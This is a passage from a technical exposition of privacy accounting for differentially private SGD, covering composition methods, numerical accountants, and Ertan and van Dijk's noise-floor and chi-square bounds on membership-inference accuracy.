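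For a Gaussian step with shift μ = 1/σ, an observation x has privacy loss μx − μ²/2. When the record is present, this loss is normal with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. In the 100-step run, each step's loss has mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1. The means add up to 0.5 and the variances to 1, so the total loss has the same distribution as the loss for distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(1, 1), and the run is exactly 1-GDP. By the same calculation, k full-batch steps together are (√k/σ)-GDP.

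The attacker's best test is to add the 100 numbers and divide by 10. The noise in the result has a standard deviation of 1, and the record, if present, shifts the result by 1. The best attack accuracy is therefore 69 per cent.

### Adding up pairs

The oldest methods describe each step by one (ε, δ) pair. Basic composition adds these pairs, so k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (kε, kδ). For a total δ of 10⁻⁵ over the 100-step run, each step can have δ = 10⁻⁷. The exact formula for one Gaussian step then gives ε = 0.45, so the total ε is about 45.

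Basic composition allows for every step having its largest permitted loss in the attacker's favour. In a real run, some steps point towards membership and others away from it, and much of this cancels. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used the cancellation in 2010 to prove advanced composition. It gives the run a total δ of kδ + δ′, where δ′ is an extra allowance that the analyst chooses, and

ε_total = ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

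The first term covers fluctuations in the privacy loss, which grow only as √k. The second covers the average loss, which always favours the attacker and grows in proportion to k, but is tiny when ε is small. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0 per step, basic composition gives a total ε of 100, while advanced composition gives 5.8 at δ′ = 10⁻⁵.

In the 100-step run, however, advanced composition gives an ε of about 49 even with the most favourable split of δ, a worse bound than simple addition gives. The formula works well only when each step's ε is small compared with 1/√k, which is 0.1 here. A typical step's privacy loss is about 0.1, but its ε is more than four times as large because it has to cover everything except outputs with a probability of around one in ten million.

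A Gaussian step satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, and Gopi and colleagues point out that composing any one of them gives a weaker guarantee than necessary. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the best possible composition rule for identical pairs in 2015. Murtagh and Vadhan then showed that the exact calculation for differing pairs is #P-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it is very unlikely to exist. Neither result solves the problem Gopi and colleagues describe, because both start from pairs, which leave out most of the information about each step.

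### Moments and Rényi divergence

Abadi and colleagues avoided pairs until the end of the calculation. Their moments accountant tracks averages of exponentials of the loss. Mironov's Rényi differential privacy, from 2017, put the method in a more general form. For each order t above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_t = ln(E[e^((t−1)L)]) / (t − 1)

where the average again assumes that the record is present. A higher order gives more weight to rare, large losses. The expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, so the divergences of the steps add up separately at each order. For adaptive steps, the accountant adds the largest divergence that each step could have. A program does this for a list of orders, converts each total into an (ε, δ) pair and keeps the best. Gopi and colleagues note that the running time does not depend on the number of steps, but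 that the method gives only an upper bound and no way of making it as accurate as one likes.

For a Gaussian step, D_t = tμ²/2, which is linear in t. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), the unit in which the Census Bureau tracked its noise, records only the slope, ρ = μ²/2. In the 100-step run, ρ is 0.005 for each step and 0.5 in total. The accounting is still exact at this point, because ρ = 0.5 and μ = 1 describe the same Gaussian pair.

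The slack enters with the conversion to ε. Markov's inequality limits the probability that the loss exceeds ε to at most e^((t−1)(D_t−ε)). Setting this equal to δ and choosing the best order t gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple conversion gives ε = 5.3, while the exact Gaussian formula gives 4.4. The simple conversion is loose in two places. First, it uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability of a loss above 5.3 at 10⁻⁵, but the true probability is 8 × 10⁻⁷. Second, it counts that whole probability as δ, although only the 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ above the e^ε limit should count. Together, these overstate δ at ε = 5.3 almost eightyfold.

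Later conversions from Rényi divergences to (ε, δ) are tighter, but Gomez and colleagues cite proofs that the conversion is always lossy. Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Enhancement of Privacy Bounds for Mixture Mechanisms via f-Differential Privacy*, explain the loss using the trade-off curve. A divergence is easy to calculate from the curve because it is an integral over the whole curve, but the curve is hard to recover from the divergence because the integral blends good protection at one false positive rate with poor protection at another.

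### Keeping the whole distribution

Numerical accountants keep the full distribution of the privacy loss. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, which the fast Fourier transform (FFT) algorithm computes quickly. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) applied this method to privacy accounting. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extended it to runs whose steps differ, for example because the noise changes partway through, and showed how to set the accountant's parameters for a desired accuracy.

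The program cuts off the extreme ends of each step's loss distribution, rounds the rest to a grid, convolves the results and applies the formula for δ(ε). Each approximation adds an error, and the main difficulty is keeping the total small over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded distribution to match the original's average. The rounding errors of different steps then partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as √k instead of k. A much coarser grid is therefore enough, and the running time also grows roughly as √k when all the steps are alike. The program outputs nearly identical upper and lower bounds on the true δ(ε) curve. Gopi and colleagues checked it on full-batch training, and the exact curve for μ = √k/σ fell between the two bounds. The program accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰, because ordinary computer arithmetic becomes unreliable below that. *Faster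 Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (2022) describes a further speed-up.

An accountant still needs a loss distribution to start from. The true one depends on the dataset, the current model and the target's gradient, none of which the accountant knows. It uses a dominating pair instead: two fixed distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart, at every false positive rate, as the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. For a full-batch step the pair is N(0, 1) and N(1/σ, 1), because clipping prevents any record from shifting the sum further. If each record enters the batch independently with probability p, the second distribution becomes a mixture:

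(1 − p)·N(0, 1) + p·N(1/σ, 1)

Adding a record and removing one give different curves here, so the accountant calculates both and reports the worse.

Gomez and colleagues explain that dominating pairs also compose. Drawing once, independently, from each step's pair produces a combined pair that dominates the whole run, even though the real steps depend on one another. An accountant therefore needs only σ, p and the number of steps.

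A numerical accountant is exact only for its dominating pair. If no real training task leaks as much as that pair, the result still overstates the leakage. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) rules this out for random allocation, which assigns each record to one random round per epoch. It constructs a model, loss and optimiser that reproduce the pair exactly. An accountant given only σ and the numbers of rounds and epochs therefore cannot certify less noise than the exact calculation requires.

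### The central-limit shortcut

A sum of many small, independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, and a normal privacy loss of the right mean and variance is Gaussian differential privacy. Dong and colleagues built an approximate accountant on this fact. For batches that include each record with probability p, Bu and colleagues derived a one-line version in 2019:

μ ≈ p·√(k(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

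The formula uses the variance of the privacy loss and ignores the rest of its distribution. Let Y be the likelihood ratio for a step that always includes the target. If the step includes the target only with probability p, the ratio is 1 + p(Y − 1). When the target is not in the training data, Y has variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so k steps contribute a total variance of kp²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). The formula sets μ² equal to this total. For the 100-step run, where p = 1, it gives μ = 1.0025 instead of 1.

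Gopi and colleagues tested the approximation on DP-SGD with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The approximation gave an ε well below the true value, while the Rényi accountant gave one well above it.

Rare observations explain the shortfall. With these settings, an observation of 0 changes the loss by only −0.0005, but an observation of 6 adds 0.6. If the record is in the data, the probability of at least one observation above 6 in 1,000 steps is about two in a million, which is 20 times the chosen δ. The approximation replaces the total loss with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.06, which makes a loss of 0.6 practically impossible because it is almost ten standard deviations from the mean.

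Ertan and van Dijk prove exactly when a limit of this kind holds for random allocation. With M rounds per epoch and E epochs, p is 1/M and k is EM, so the formula becomes

μ = √(E(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)

The trade-off curve converges to the Gaussian curve with this μ if σ stays fixed while M grows and E/M approaches a constant. They add that "a limit is not a bound", because convergence guarantees nothing about a run of a particular length.

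The formula breaks down badly if σ shrinks as M grows. For one epoch with σ = 1/√(2 ln M), the noise level that Ertan and van Dijk identify as a threshold, e^(1/σ²) equals M² and μ is almost exactly √M. When M = 1,000, σ is 0.27 and μ is about 32, which would mean that the attacker almost never makes a mistake.

The attacker does much worse. The record raises one of the M numbers by √(2 ln M), or 3.7 in this example, which is roughly the largest value that noise alone produces among M draws. About half the time the raised number exceeds all the others, and otherwise the attacker cannot tell it from the rest. The true advantage is therefore near one half, which corresponds to an attack accuracy of about 75 per cent. Ertan and van Dijk prove a lower bound on the advantage that holds at every finite M and equals 0.45 at M = 1,000.

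The formula goes wrong here because almost all of the variance comes from observations that hardly ever occur. Most of it comes from values near 2/σ, which is 7.4 for M = 1,000, and noise alone produces such a value less than once in ten billion epochs. The variance is therefore a poor guide to the outputs an attacker will see. The approximation greatly overstates the leakage here but understated it in the test by Gopi and colleagues, so its error can go in either direction.

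Closed formulas can also become loose when composed over epochs. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (Ertan, 2026) gives a bound for one epoch. When this bound is composed over E epochs, its distance from random guessing grows in proportion to E, and it can establish near-perfect privacy only if E is much smaller than √M, where M is the number of rounds per epoch. The limit theorem shows that, at fixed σ, E much smaller than M is enough. With 10,000 rounds per epoch, the first condition requires far fewer than 100 epochs and the second far fewer than 10,000.

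### What exact accounting leaves unchanged

A numerical accountant removes the slack of the Rényi conversion and the error of the central-limit formula, but this helps little if the developer then publishes only a single (ε, δ) pair. The table shows the ε that each method assigns to the 100-step run, and how often an attacker could detect a member at a false positive rate of 1 per cent if that pair were the only information available.

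| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | True positive rate permitted at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 45 | practically 100% |
| Advanced composition | 49 | practically 100% |
| Rényi (zCDP), simple conversion | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| Exact calculation, one pair | 4.4 | 80% |
| Exact calculation, whole curve | – | 9.2% |

Correcting the conversion lowers 5.3 to 4.4. The drop from 80 to 9.2 per cent requires the rest of the curve or, for a Gaussian run like this one, the value of μ. Every row describes the same run. An attacker who sees all 100 updates can achieve the 9.2 per cent in the last row, and the best attack accuracy is 69 per cent whichever accountant the developer uses.

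As in the GPT-2 example, better accounting leads to more leakage if the developer keeps the same privacy target and uses the difference to improve accuracy. If the policy allows ε = 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple Rényi conversion requires σ = 10 for the 100 steps, while the exact formula permits σ = 8.5. The lower noise raises μ to 1.18 and the best attack accuracy to 72 per cent. Savings like this are a large part of the reason for building better accountants. Gopi and colleagues observe that reducing the calculated ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget.

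All these methods also assume that the attacker sees every update. A more precise convolution cannot remove that assumption, because it is already part of the dominating pair.

At low noise, the worst-case ε is large even under exact accounting. Ertan and van Dijk applied two accountants by Chua and colleagues to CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches of 128 images, which gives M = 390 rounds per epoch. They set σ to 1/√(2 ln M), or 0.29, and δ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. One accountant gives a lower bound on ε and the other an upper bound. After one epoch, the bounds agree to within 0.01, at 19.5. After 25 epochs, the lower bound is 219. With the bounds this close, better accounting cannot reduce ε noticeably. Lowering it would require more noise, fewer steps, a different way of drawing batches or a weaker assumption about what the attacker sees.

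## How little noise can be added before membership becomes detectable?

Instead of calculating the guarantee for a given σ, as accountants do, Ertan and van Dijk ask how small σ can be before a worst-case adversary is certain to keep a substantial advantage. Their theorem covers one epoch with shuffled batches, in which the algorithm puts the data in random order and cuts them into M equal batches, one per round. For every M of at least 2, at least one of these inequalities holds:

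σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

The right-hand side of the first inequality is the noise floor. If σ is below it, the separation κ satisfies the second inequality, so the advantage is at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). This bound is 0.44 for M = 390 and rises slowly towards 0.5 as M grows. The proof needs only a simple attack and a standard inequality about the normal distribution.

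### One raised number among M

If the target's record is absent, the adversary's M numbers, x_1 to x_M, are independent draws from N(0, 1). If the record is present, the number from the round that used it is drawn from N(1/σ, 1) instead, and that round is equally likely to be any of the M.

If the adversary knew that this was round j, the likelihood ratio would depend only on x_j and equal e^(x_j/σ − 1/(2σ²)), because the other numbers have the same distribution either way. Since it does not know the round, it averages over all M possibilities:

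L = (1/M) · Σ e^(x_j/σ − 1/(2σ²))

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best tests return "used" when L exceeds a threshold. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, analyse a general family of detection problems that includes this one, and note that a threshold of 1 minimises the sum of the two error rates. That threshold therefore achieves the full advantage.

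The error rates of this test have no simple formula, so Ertan and van Dijk replace it with the maximum test, which returns "used" when the largest of the M numbers exceeds a threshold h. The maximum test performs almost as well when σ is small, because the exponential function then makes the largest number dominate the sum. The proof still holds with this replacement, because the best test has at least as large an advantage as the maximum test.

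Adding up all the numbers works badly here because the record raises only one of them, while the sum includes the noise from all M. It was the best attack on the 100-step run with full batches, where the record raised every number slightly. With M = 390 and σ at the floor, a test based on the sum is right only 53 per cent of the time.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) had already used the largest number to find lower bounds on the leakage of shuffled DP-SGD. Their program tried every threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01 and kept the best, but had to repeat this search for each combination of σ and M. Ertan and van Dijk choose one convenient threshold, which gives a formula that depends only on M.

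### The proof

Without the record, the largest number stays below h only if all M numbers do, which has probability Φ(h)^M. The false positive rate is therefore

1 − Φ(h)^M

With the record, the test misses if the raised number stays below h, which has probability Φ(h − 1/σ), and the other M − 1 numbers do as well. The noise in different rounds is independent, so the false negative rate is

Φ(h − 1/σ) · Φ(h)^(M−1)

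This is the same whichever round used the record, so the adversary's ignorance of the round does not change it.

If the threshold h is 1/σ, the mean of the raised number, that number is equally likely to fall above or below it. The first factor is then Φ(0) = ½, so the false negative rate is at most ½.

It remains to show that false positives are rare. The probability that a standard normal draw exceeds a positive value t satisfies

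Φ(−t) < e^(−t²/2) / (t·√(2π))

When σ is exactly at the floor, the threshold is t = √(2 ln M). Then e^(−t²/2) equals 1/M, and the bound becomes

Φ(−1/σ) < 1/(M·√(4π ln M))

The chance that at least one of M draws exceeds the threshold is at most M times the chance for a single draw. The single-draw chance is below 1/(M√(4π ln M)), so the false positive rate is below 1/√(4π ln M). If σ is below the floor, the threshold is higher and false positives are rarer.

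The advantage is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. One minus the false positive rate is Φ(1/σ)^M, and the false negative rate is almost exactly half of that. The advantage is therefore about ½Φ(1/σ)^M, which is at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). Dividing this lower bound by √2 gives the bound on κ.

The word "almost" accounts for a small correction, needed because the false negative rate contains the power M − 1 instead of M. Ertan and van Dijk's proof includes this correction as the factor 1 − 2/(M·√(4π ln M)), but their theorem omits it. The omission is harmless because the tail inequality overstates the false positive rate, and this slack is larger than the correction. Even at M = 2, the test's actual advantage is 0.335, compared with the 0.331 guaranteed by the theorem.

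### A worked example with 390 rounds

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the noise floor is 0.29. At that noise level, the record raises one of the 390 numbers by 3.45 on average.

With a threshold of 3.45, the maximum test has a false positive rate of 10.2 per cent and misses 44.9 per cent of members. Its advantage is therefore 0.449, and its accuracy is 72.4 per cent if members and non-members are equally common. The theorem's simpler formula gives a lower bound of 72.1 per cent. Lowering the threshold from the proof's 3.45 to 3.29 raises the accuracy only slightly, to 73.2 per cent.

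At the same noise level, an adversary who knew which round to look at would be right 96 per cent of the time. Hiding the record among 390 rounds therefore gives real protection, but the adversary is still right well above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

More rounds barely lower the floor. Ertan and van Dijk calculate it for batches of 256 on two much larger collections:

| Dataset | Records | Rounds per epoch | Noise floor |
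|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (labelled photographs) | 1.3 million | about 5,000 | 0.24 |
| LAION-5B (images with captions) | 5.8 billion | about 23 million | 0.17 |

LAION-5B has more than 4,000 times as many records as ImageNet, but its floor is only about 30 per cent lower. Halving the floor requires raising the number of rounds, M, to the fourth power, which would increase 390 rounds to about 23 billion.

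### Why √(2 ln M)?

A raised number goes undetected only if noise alone often produces numbers as large. A single standard normal draw rarely exceeds 3, but the largest of many draws often does. Among M draws, the expected number above t is M·Φ(−t), and Φ(−t) shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). This expected number is about 1 when e^(−t²/2) is about 1/M, which gives t ≈ √(2 ln M).

This value is an upper limit on the average size of the largest draw, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as M grows. The largest draw is usually somewhat smaller. For 390 draws, its median is 2.92, while √(2 ln M) is 3.45. For 23 million draws, the two values are 5.42 and 5.82. At the floor, the raised number is therefore centred slightly above the usual range of the noise, so the test produces few false positives.

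Ertan and van Dijk stress that the scale comes from the distributions, not from their choice to measure leakage by separation. Any measure of how easily an adversary can tell the two cases apart will change around the same noise level. The exact formula, however, depends on the noise being Gaussian. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the corresponding boundary for a much wider class of distributions, where it depends on how the log-likelihood ratio behaves at an extreme quantile of the noise.

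### Is the threshold sharp?

The theorem shows that noise below the floor leaves a large advantage, but not that noise above the floor removes it. An older statistical literature on sparse detection, the problem of finding a few raised means among many noisy measurements, largely answers what happens above the floor. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, mention two applications, detecting covert radio communication and detecting a bioweapon attack early, when a few places may show slightly more symptoms than usual and nobody knows in advance which ones.

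In their model, each of n numbers has a probability of n^(−β) of being raised, independently of the others, and the raised numbers have mean √(2r ln n). The exponent β controls how rare they are, and r controls how far they stand out. The statistician Yuri Ingster had found a sharp boundary between detectable and undetectable signals. For β between ¾ and 1 it is

r = (1 − √(1 − β))²

As n grows, the sum of the best test's two error rates tends to 0 if r is above the boundary and to 1, which is no better than guessing, if r is below it. *Detection of sparse additive functions* (2010) uses the same boundary for a closely related model.

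As β approaches 1, the expected number of raised means falls towards one and the boundary approaches r = 1. The required mean is then √(2 ln n), which matches the noise floor when n = M. Donoho and Jin prove that the maximum test reaches the best possible boundary when β is at least ¾. When there are more signals, it can fail where better tests succeed. Ertan and van Dijk's simple test is therefore well suited to a record that enters a single round.

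These results do not quite settle the question for DP-SGD, because they require β below 1 and shuffling raises exactly one number. Addario-Berry and colleagues cover that case but leave a gap between two thresholds. They prove that the maximum test succeeds once the shift exceeds √(2 ln M) by a suitable constant. Their proof that every test performs badly applies only when the shift is below roughly √(ln M), which corresponds to noise √2 times the floor. They remark that the constant in this second result can be improved.

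The gap comes from using the variance of L to show that detection is hard. When the record is not in the training data, L has mean 1 and variance (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M. Near the floor, most of that variance comes from the same rare observations around 2/σ that make the central-limit formula for μ inaccurate.

Leaving them out gives a sharper answer. Suppose the sum in L includes only the numbers below √(2 ln M). Without the record, this changes L only if some draw exceeds √(2 ln M), and the proof above shows that the probability of this tends to 0. The trimmed version of L has mean Φ(√(2 ln M) − 1/σ). At the floor or above it, its variance also tends to 0, so L settles near that mean. The advantage equals the average of max(0, 1 − L) when the record is absent, and therefore, for large M,

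advantage ≈ Φ(1/σ − √(2 ln M))

The floor therefore becomes a sharp threshold as M grows. The advantage tends to 0 if σ stays a fixed percentage above the floor, and the maximum test's advantage tends to 1 if σ stays a fixed percentage below it. Exactly at the floor, the advantage tends to ½, so the theorem's limiting value there is the best possible. Well below the floor, the theorem's bound is very loose, because it still guarantees an advantage of only about ½.

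At realistic values of M, the advantage moves gradually from small to large over a range of about two units in 1/σ, while √(2 ln M) is only 3.5 for 390 rounds and 5.8 for 23 million. The table gives the accuracy of the maximum test with its best threshold, and the last column gives the limit for the best possible test.

| Noise, relative to the floor | M = 390 | M = 23 million | Limit as M grows |
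|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Equal | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| 1.5 times | 57% | 52% | 50% |

Proving good privacy at finite M requires more noise than the floor. Ertan's closed formula for random allocation can give a curve close to that of random guessing, but it applies only when σ is at least √(3/ln M). This is about 2.4 times the floor, or 0.71 at M = 390. The limiting formula suggests that much of this extra noise is needed only to get a simple bound that holds at every M.

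### Poisson subsampling

Random allocation produces the same M numbers as shuffling once the adversary has removed the other gradients, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. Poisson subsampling differs because it includes the record in each round independently. With probability 1/M per round, the record enters one round on average but may enter several or none.

The probability that it enters none is (1 − 1/M)^M, which is just under 1/e, or 37 per cent. In those epochs the record has no effect on the output, and the adversary can only guess. In the other 63 per cent it enters at least once. Further appearances only help the adversary, since each gives the maximum test another raised number to find. Ertan and van Dijk therefore treat every such epoch as if the record had entered exactly once. Writing p for the probability that it never enters, they obtain

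f_Poisson(a) ≤ p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·f_shuffled(a)

The first term is the line of random guessing, which has no separation. The separation under Poisson subsampling is therefore at least 1 − p times the separation under shuffling. Replacing p by 1/e turns this factor into 1 − 1/e, and the replacement is safe because p is always slightly smaller than 1/e. Below the same noise floor,

κ ≥ (1 − 1/e)·(1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

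For 390 rounds, this guarantees an advantage of 0.28 and an attack accuracy of 64 per cent. The actual leakage is greater, because the argument ignores the benefit of repeated appearances. The maximum test's false negative rate under Poisson subsampling is

[(1 − 1/M)·Φ(h) + (1/M)·Φ(h − 1/σ)]^M

At the floor, with h = 1/σ, the test misses 54.5 per cent of members and has a false positive rate of 10.2 per cent, so its accuracy is 67.7 per cent.

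Unlike shuffling, Poisson subsampling also caps one-epoch leakage. Even with no noise, an adversary who relies on these numbers can be right at most about 82 per cent of the time, because 37 per cent of runs never use the record.

### From separation to ε

The theorem also limits how small ε can be when the noise is below the floor. Substituting its bound on κ into the inequality ε ≥ ln((1 + κ√2 − 2δ)/(1 − κ√2)) gives a minimum ε of 0.95 for 390 rounds and δ = 1/50,000. As M grows and δ shrinks, this minimum approaches ln 3, about 1.10. With δ = 10⁻⁸, Ertan and van Dijk calculate minimums of 0.96 for 1,000 rounds and 1.01 for five million. Under Poisson subsampling, the corresponding minimums are 0.58 and 0.60.

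The corollary gives only a weak lower limit on ε, because it uses the middle of the trade-off curve rather than the corner where false positives are extremely rare. An ε of 1 would normally count as strong protection, so reading the limit as an estimate would be falsely reassuring. The maximum test can reach the low-false-positive corner with a higher threshold. In the 390-round example, a threshold of 7.4 detects a member only four times in 100,000, but it raises a false alarm only about once in 38 billion epochs. At δ = 1/50,000, these rates imply an ε of at least 13.5.

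The accountants' value of 19.5 for this run is higher again, by roughly ln 390. The maximum test doesn't use knowledge of which round contained the record, but Chua and colleagues show that shuffled batches can reveal it. Each batch has a fixed size, so the one with the target's position contains one fewer of the other records. If the other records' gradients all point in the opposite direction to the target's, the noisy sum of that batch stands out. Ertan and van Dijk leave this and other clues out of their analysis.

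### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a record whose clipped gradient has the full length C in the round that uses it, and a given dataset may contain few such records. If the target's gradient has length C/2, it raises one number by only half as much, and the record's noise floor is half as high. At σ = 0.29 with 390 rounds, the maximum test would detect such a record with only 53 per cent accuracy. A smaller C leaves more records fully exposed because it brings more gradients to exactly the full length.

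The theorem also assumes that M divides the number of records, so that every record enters a batch. The CIFAR-10 example does not quite meet this assumption, since 390 batches of 128 leave out 80 of the 50,000 images. Each image therefore has a 0.16 per cent chance of missing the epoch, which reduces the adversary's advantage by the same proportion.

Most training runs last longer than one epoch. The one-epoch noise floor still applies to them, because an adversary who sees every epoch can ignore all but the first and run the same test. But noise that is adequate for one epoch may be far too low for 25, since each epoch gives the adversary more evidence. In a later paper, Ertan and van Dijk calculate the noise required for several epochs of random allocation.

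The adversary also needs the numbers from all M rounds, so they must see every noisy update. Someone who sees only the final model cannot run the maximum test, and the theorem gives no lower bound on what they can learn.

### A bound on noise, not on accuracy

A run can meet the noise floor and still leak membership. When σ is at or above the floor, the first inequality is true and the theorem places no limit on κ. Setting σ exactly to the floor for 390 rounds still allows the 73 per cent attack, and a slightly larger σ makes little difference.

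The theorem also does not measure the trained model's performance. Ertan and van Dijk conclude in the abstract of their first paper that shuffled DP-SGD "cannot simultaneously achieve strong privacy and high utility" under the worst-case adversary. Their proof establishes only the minimum noise, so the claim about utility rests on experiments in which they trained models with that much noise and observed lower accuracy.

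DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size, so larger batches can reduce the disturbance to training even when the lower limit on σ rises. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, noise at the lower limit has a standard deviation of 0.29·C/128 per parameter in the averaged gradient. With batches of 4,096, the limit rises to 0.45, but the standard deviation falls to 0.45·C/4,096, about one twentieth as large. An epoch then has only 12 updates, far fewer than with the smaller batches, so the model may learn less from each pass over the data.

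## How much noise is enough, and what does it cost in accuracy?

At the noise floor, a worst-case adversary can infer membership with 73 per cent accuracy after one epoch of 390 rounds, so strong privacy needs more noise. The clearest results on how much more noise is needed are for random allocation, which assigns each record to one random round per epoch. Two papers from 2026 give formulas for a sufficient σ, and the later formula reaches the same guarantee with far fewer rounds.

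### Within 0.01 of random guessing

In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026), van Dijk and Ertan prove that one epoch with σ = 1 and about 1.14 million rounds has a trade-off curve that satisfies

f(a) ≥ 1 − a − 0.01

at every false positive rate a. The advantage is therefore at most 0.01, and no attack is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio L, which is an average of M independent terms when the record is absent. By the central limit theorem, L is roughly normal, with standard deviation s = √((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M). If L were exactly normal, the advantage would be about s/√(2π), or 0.40·s. The proof adds an allowance for L's departure from normal, using the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how large that departure can be for an average of finitely many terms.

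The allowance makes up nearly all of the bound. At σ = 1 it is 7.7·s, about 19 times the advantage under the normal approximation. With 1.14 million rounds the actual advantage is about 0.0005, far below the theorem's bound of 0.01. Using the exact third moment of the terms in the theorem, instead of a simplified bound on it, lowers the requirement to 430,000 rounds.

The theorem's bound for several epochs is the sum of the losses from each epoch. To stay within 0.01 of random guessing for 100 epochs, each epoch has to stay within 0.0001. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of this limit, so each epoch would need 11.4 billion rounds. Van Dijk and Ertan conjectured that the loss grows only as the square root of the number of epochs, but left the proof as an open problem.

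### From a variance to an attack accuracy

In their October 2026 paper, Ertan and van Dijk bound the attack accuracy without the normal approximation. They use only the variance of the likelihood ratio, which has an exact formula.

Each term of L has the form Y = e^(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)), where x is a standard normal draw if the record is absent. For such draws the average of e^(tx) is e^(t²/2). Setting t = 1/σ shows that Y has mean 1, and setting t = 2/σ shows that Y² has mean e^(1/σ²). The variance of Y is therefore e^(1/σ²) − 1. Averaging M independent terms divides the variance by M:

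χ² = (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M

Statisticians call this variance the chi-square divergence between the two output distributions.

Random allocation draws a new round for the record in every epoch. The epochs are therefore independent, and the likelihood ratio of the whole run, Λ, is the product of the E one-epoch ratios. The mean of Λ² is the product of the one-epoch means of L², each of which is 1 + χ². Since Λ has mean 1, its variance is

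c = (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1

The advantage is half the average distance between Λ and 1. An average distance is never larger than the root-mean-square distance, which here is √c, so the advantage is at most ½√c. The attack accuracy is one half plus half the advantage, which gives

attack accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼·√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

This holds for every M, E and σ, and for every attack on the noisy updates or the final model. When c is above 1, a variant of the argument gives a smaller limit on the advantage, c/(1 + c).

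For σ = 1 and M = 1,000, one epoch gives χ² = 0.00172. Its square root is 0.041, so the attack accuracy is at most 51.0 per cent. After 100 epochs, χ² is 0.187 and the limit rises to 60.8 per cent.

The formula can also be solved for the noise. To keep the advantage at or below a target λ of at most ½, it is enough to set

σ = 1/√(ln(1 + M·((1 + 4λ²)^(1/E) − 1)))

For CIFAR-10 with batches of about 128 images (M = 390), the formula gives σ = 0.60 for one epoch, 1.04 for 10 epochs and 1.45 for 25 if no attack may be right more than 55 per cent of the time (λ = 0.10). The noise floor for M = 390 is 0.29.

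The improvement over the earlier theorem is large. The table shows how many rounds each result requires to guarantee an advantage of at most 0.01 after one epoch. The last column follows from the chi-square formula.

| σ | Van Dijk and Ertan's theorem | Same, with exact third moment | Chi-square formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 billion | 1.57 billion | 134,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.7 million | 3.1 million | 12,300 |
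| 1 | 1.14 million | 430,000 | 4,300 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 million | 103,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 14.9 million | 59,100 | 710 |

The requirement in the first column rises again above σ = 1, although more noise can only help privacy. Van Dijk and Ertan attribute this rise to the simplification in the theorem.

For 100 epochs at σ = 1, the chi-square formula requires 430,000 rounds per epoch, compared with 11.4 billion under the earlier theorem. When the advantage is small, the new bound grows as √(E/M), which is the square-root dependence on epochs that van Dijk and Ertan conjectured.

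A limit on the advantage is weak for attackers who allow few false positives. With λ = 0.10 and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it permits a true positive rate of 10.1 per cent. The variance gives a better limit there. For any false positive rate a up to one half,

true positive rate ≤ a + √(c·a(1 − a))

With the least noise that meets λ = 0.10, this limit is about 0.9 per cent in the nine settings that Ertan and van Dijk used for training, but the best test reaches 0.22 to 0.24 per cent.

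### The exact advantage

Two runs can have the same variance c but different advantages. At c = 0.04 the formula limits the advantage to 0.100, but the exact value is 0.079 for 7 rounds with σ = 2.01 and 0.059 for 5,360 rounds with σ = 0.43. The gap between the limit and the exact value grows at low noise because c, like the central-limit formula for μ, depends heavily on observations that hardly ever occur. At the noise floor the formula is almost useless. For 390 rounds it limits attack accuracy to 99.9 per cent, whereas the nearly optimal maximum test reaches 73 per cent.

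Ertan and van Dijk therefore also derive the advantage exactly. It equals one minus the average of min(1, Λ), and a known identity writes min(1, Λ) as an integral over the powers Λ^(½+iu), where i is the imaginary unit. These powers are convenient because Λ is a product of independent factors, so the average of its power is the product of the one-epoch averages. Let F(u) be the average of L^(½+iu) in one epoch without the record, and let Re stand for the real part. Then

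advantage = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ (1 − Re[F(u)^E]) / (u² + ¼) du

A second one-dimensional integral gives F(u) from the distribution of a single term Y. A computer can evaluate the whole expression in a few seconds, even though the attacker's data consist of M·E numbers.

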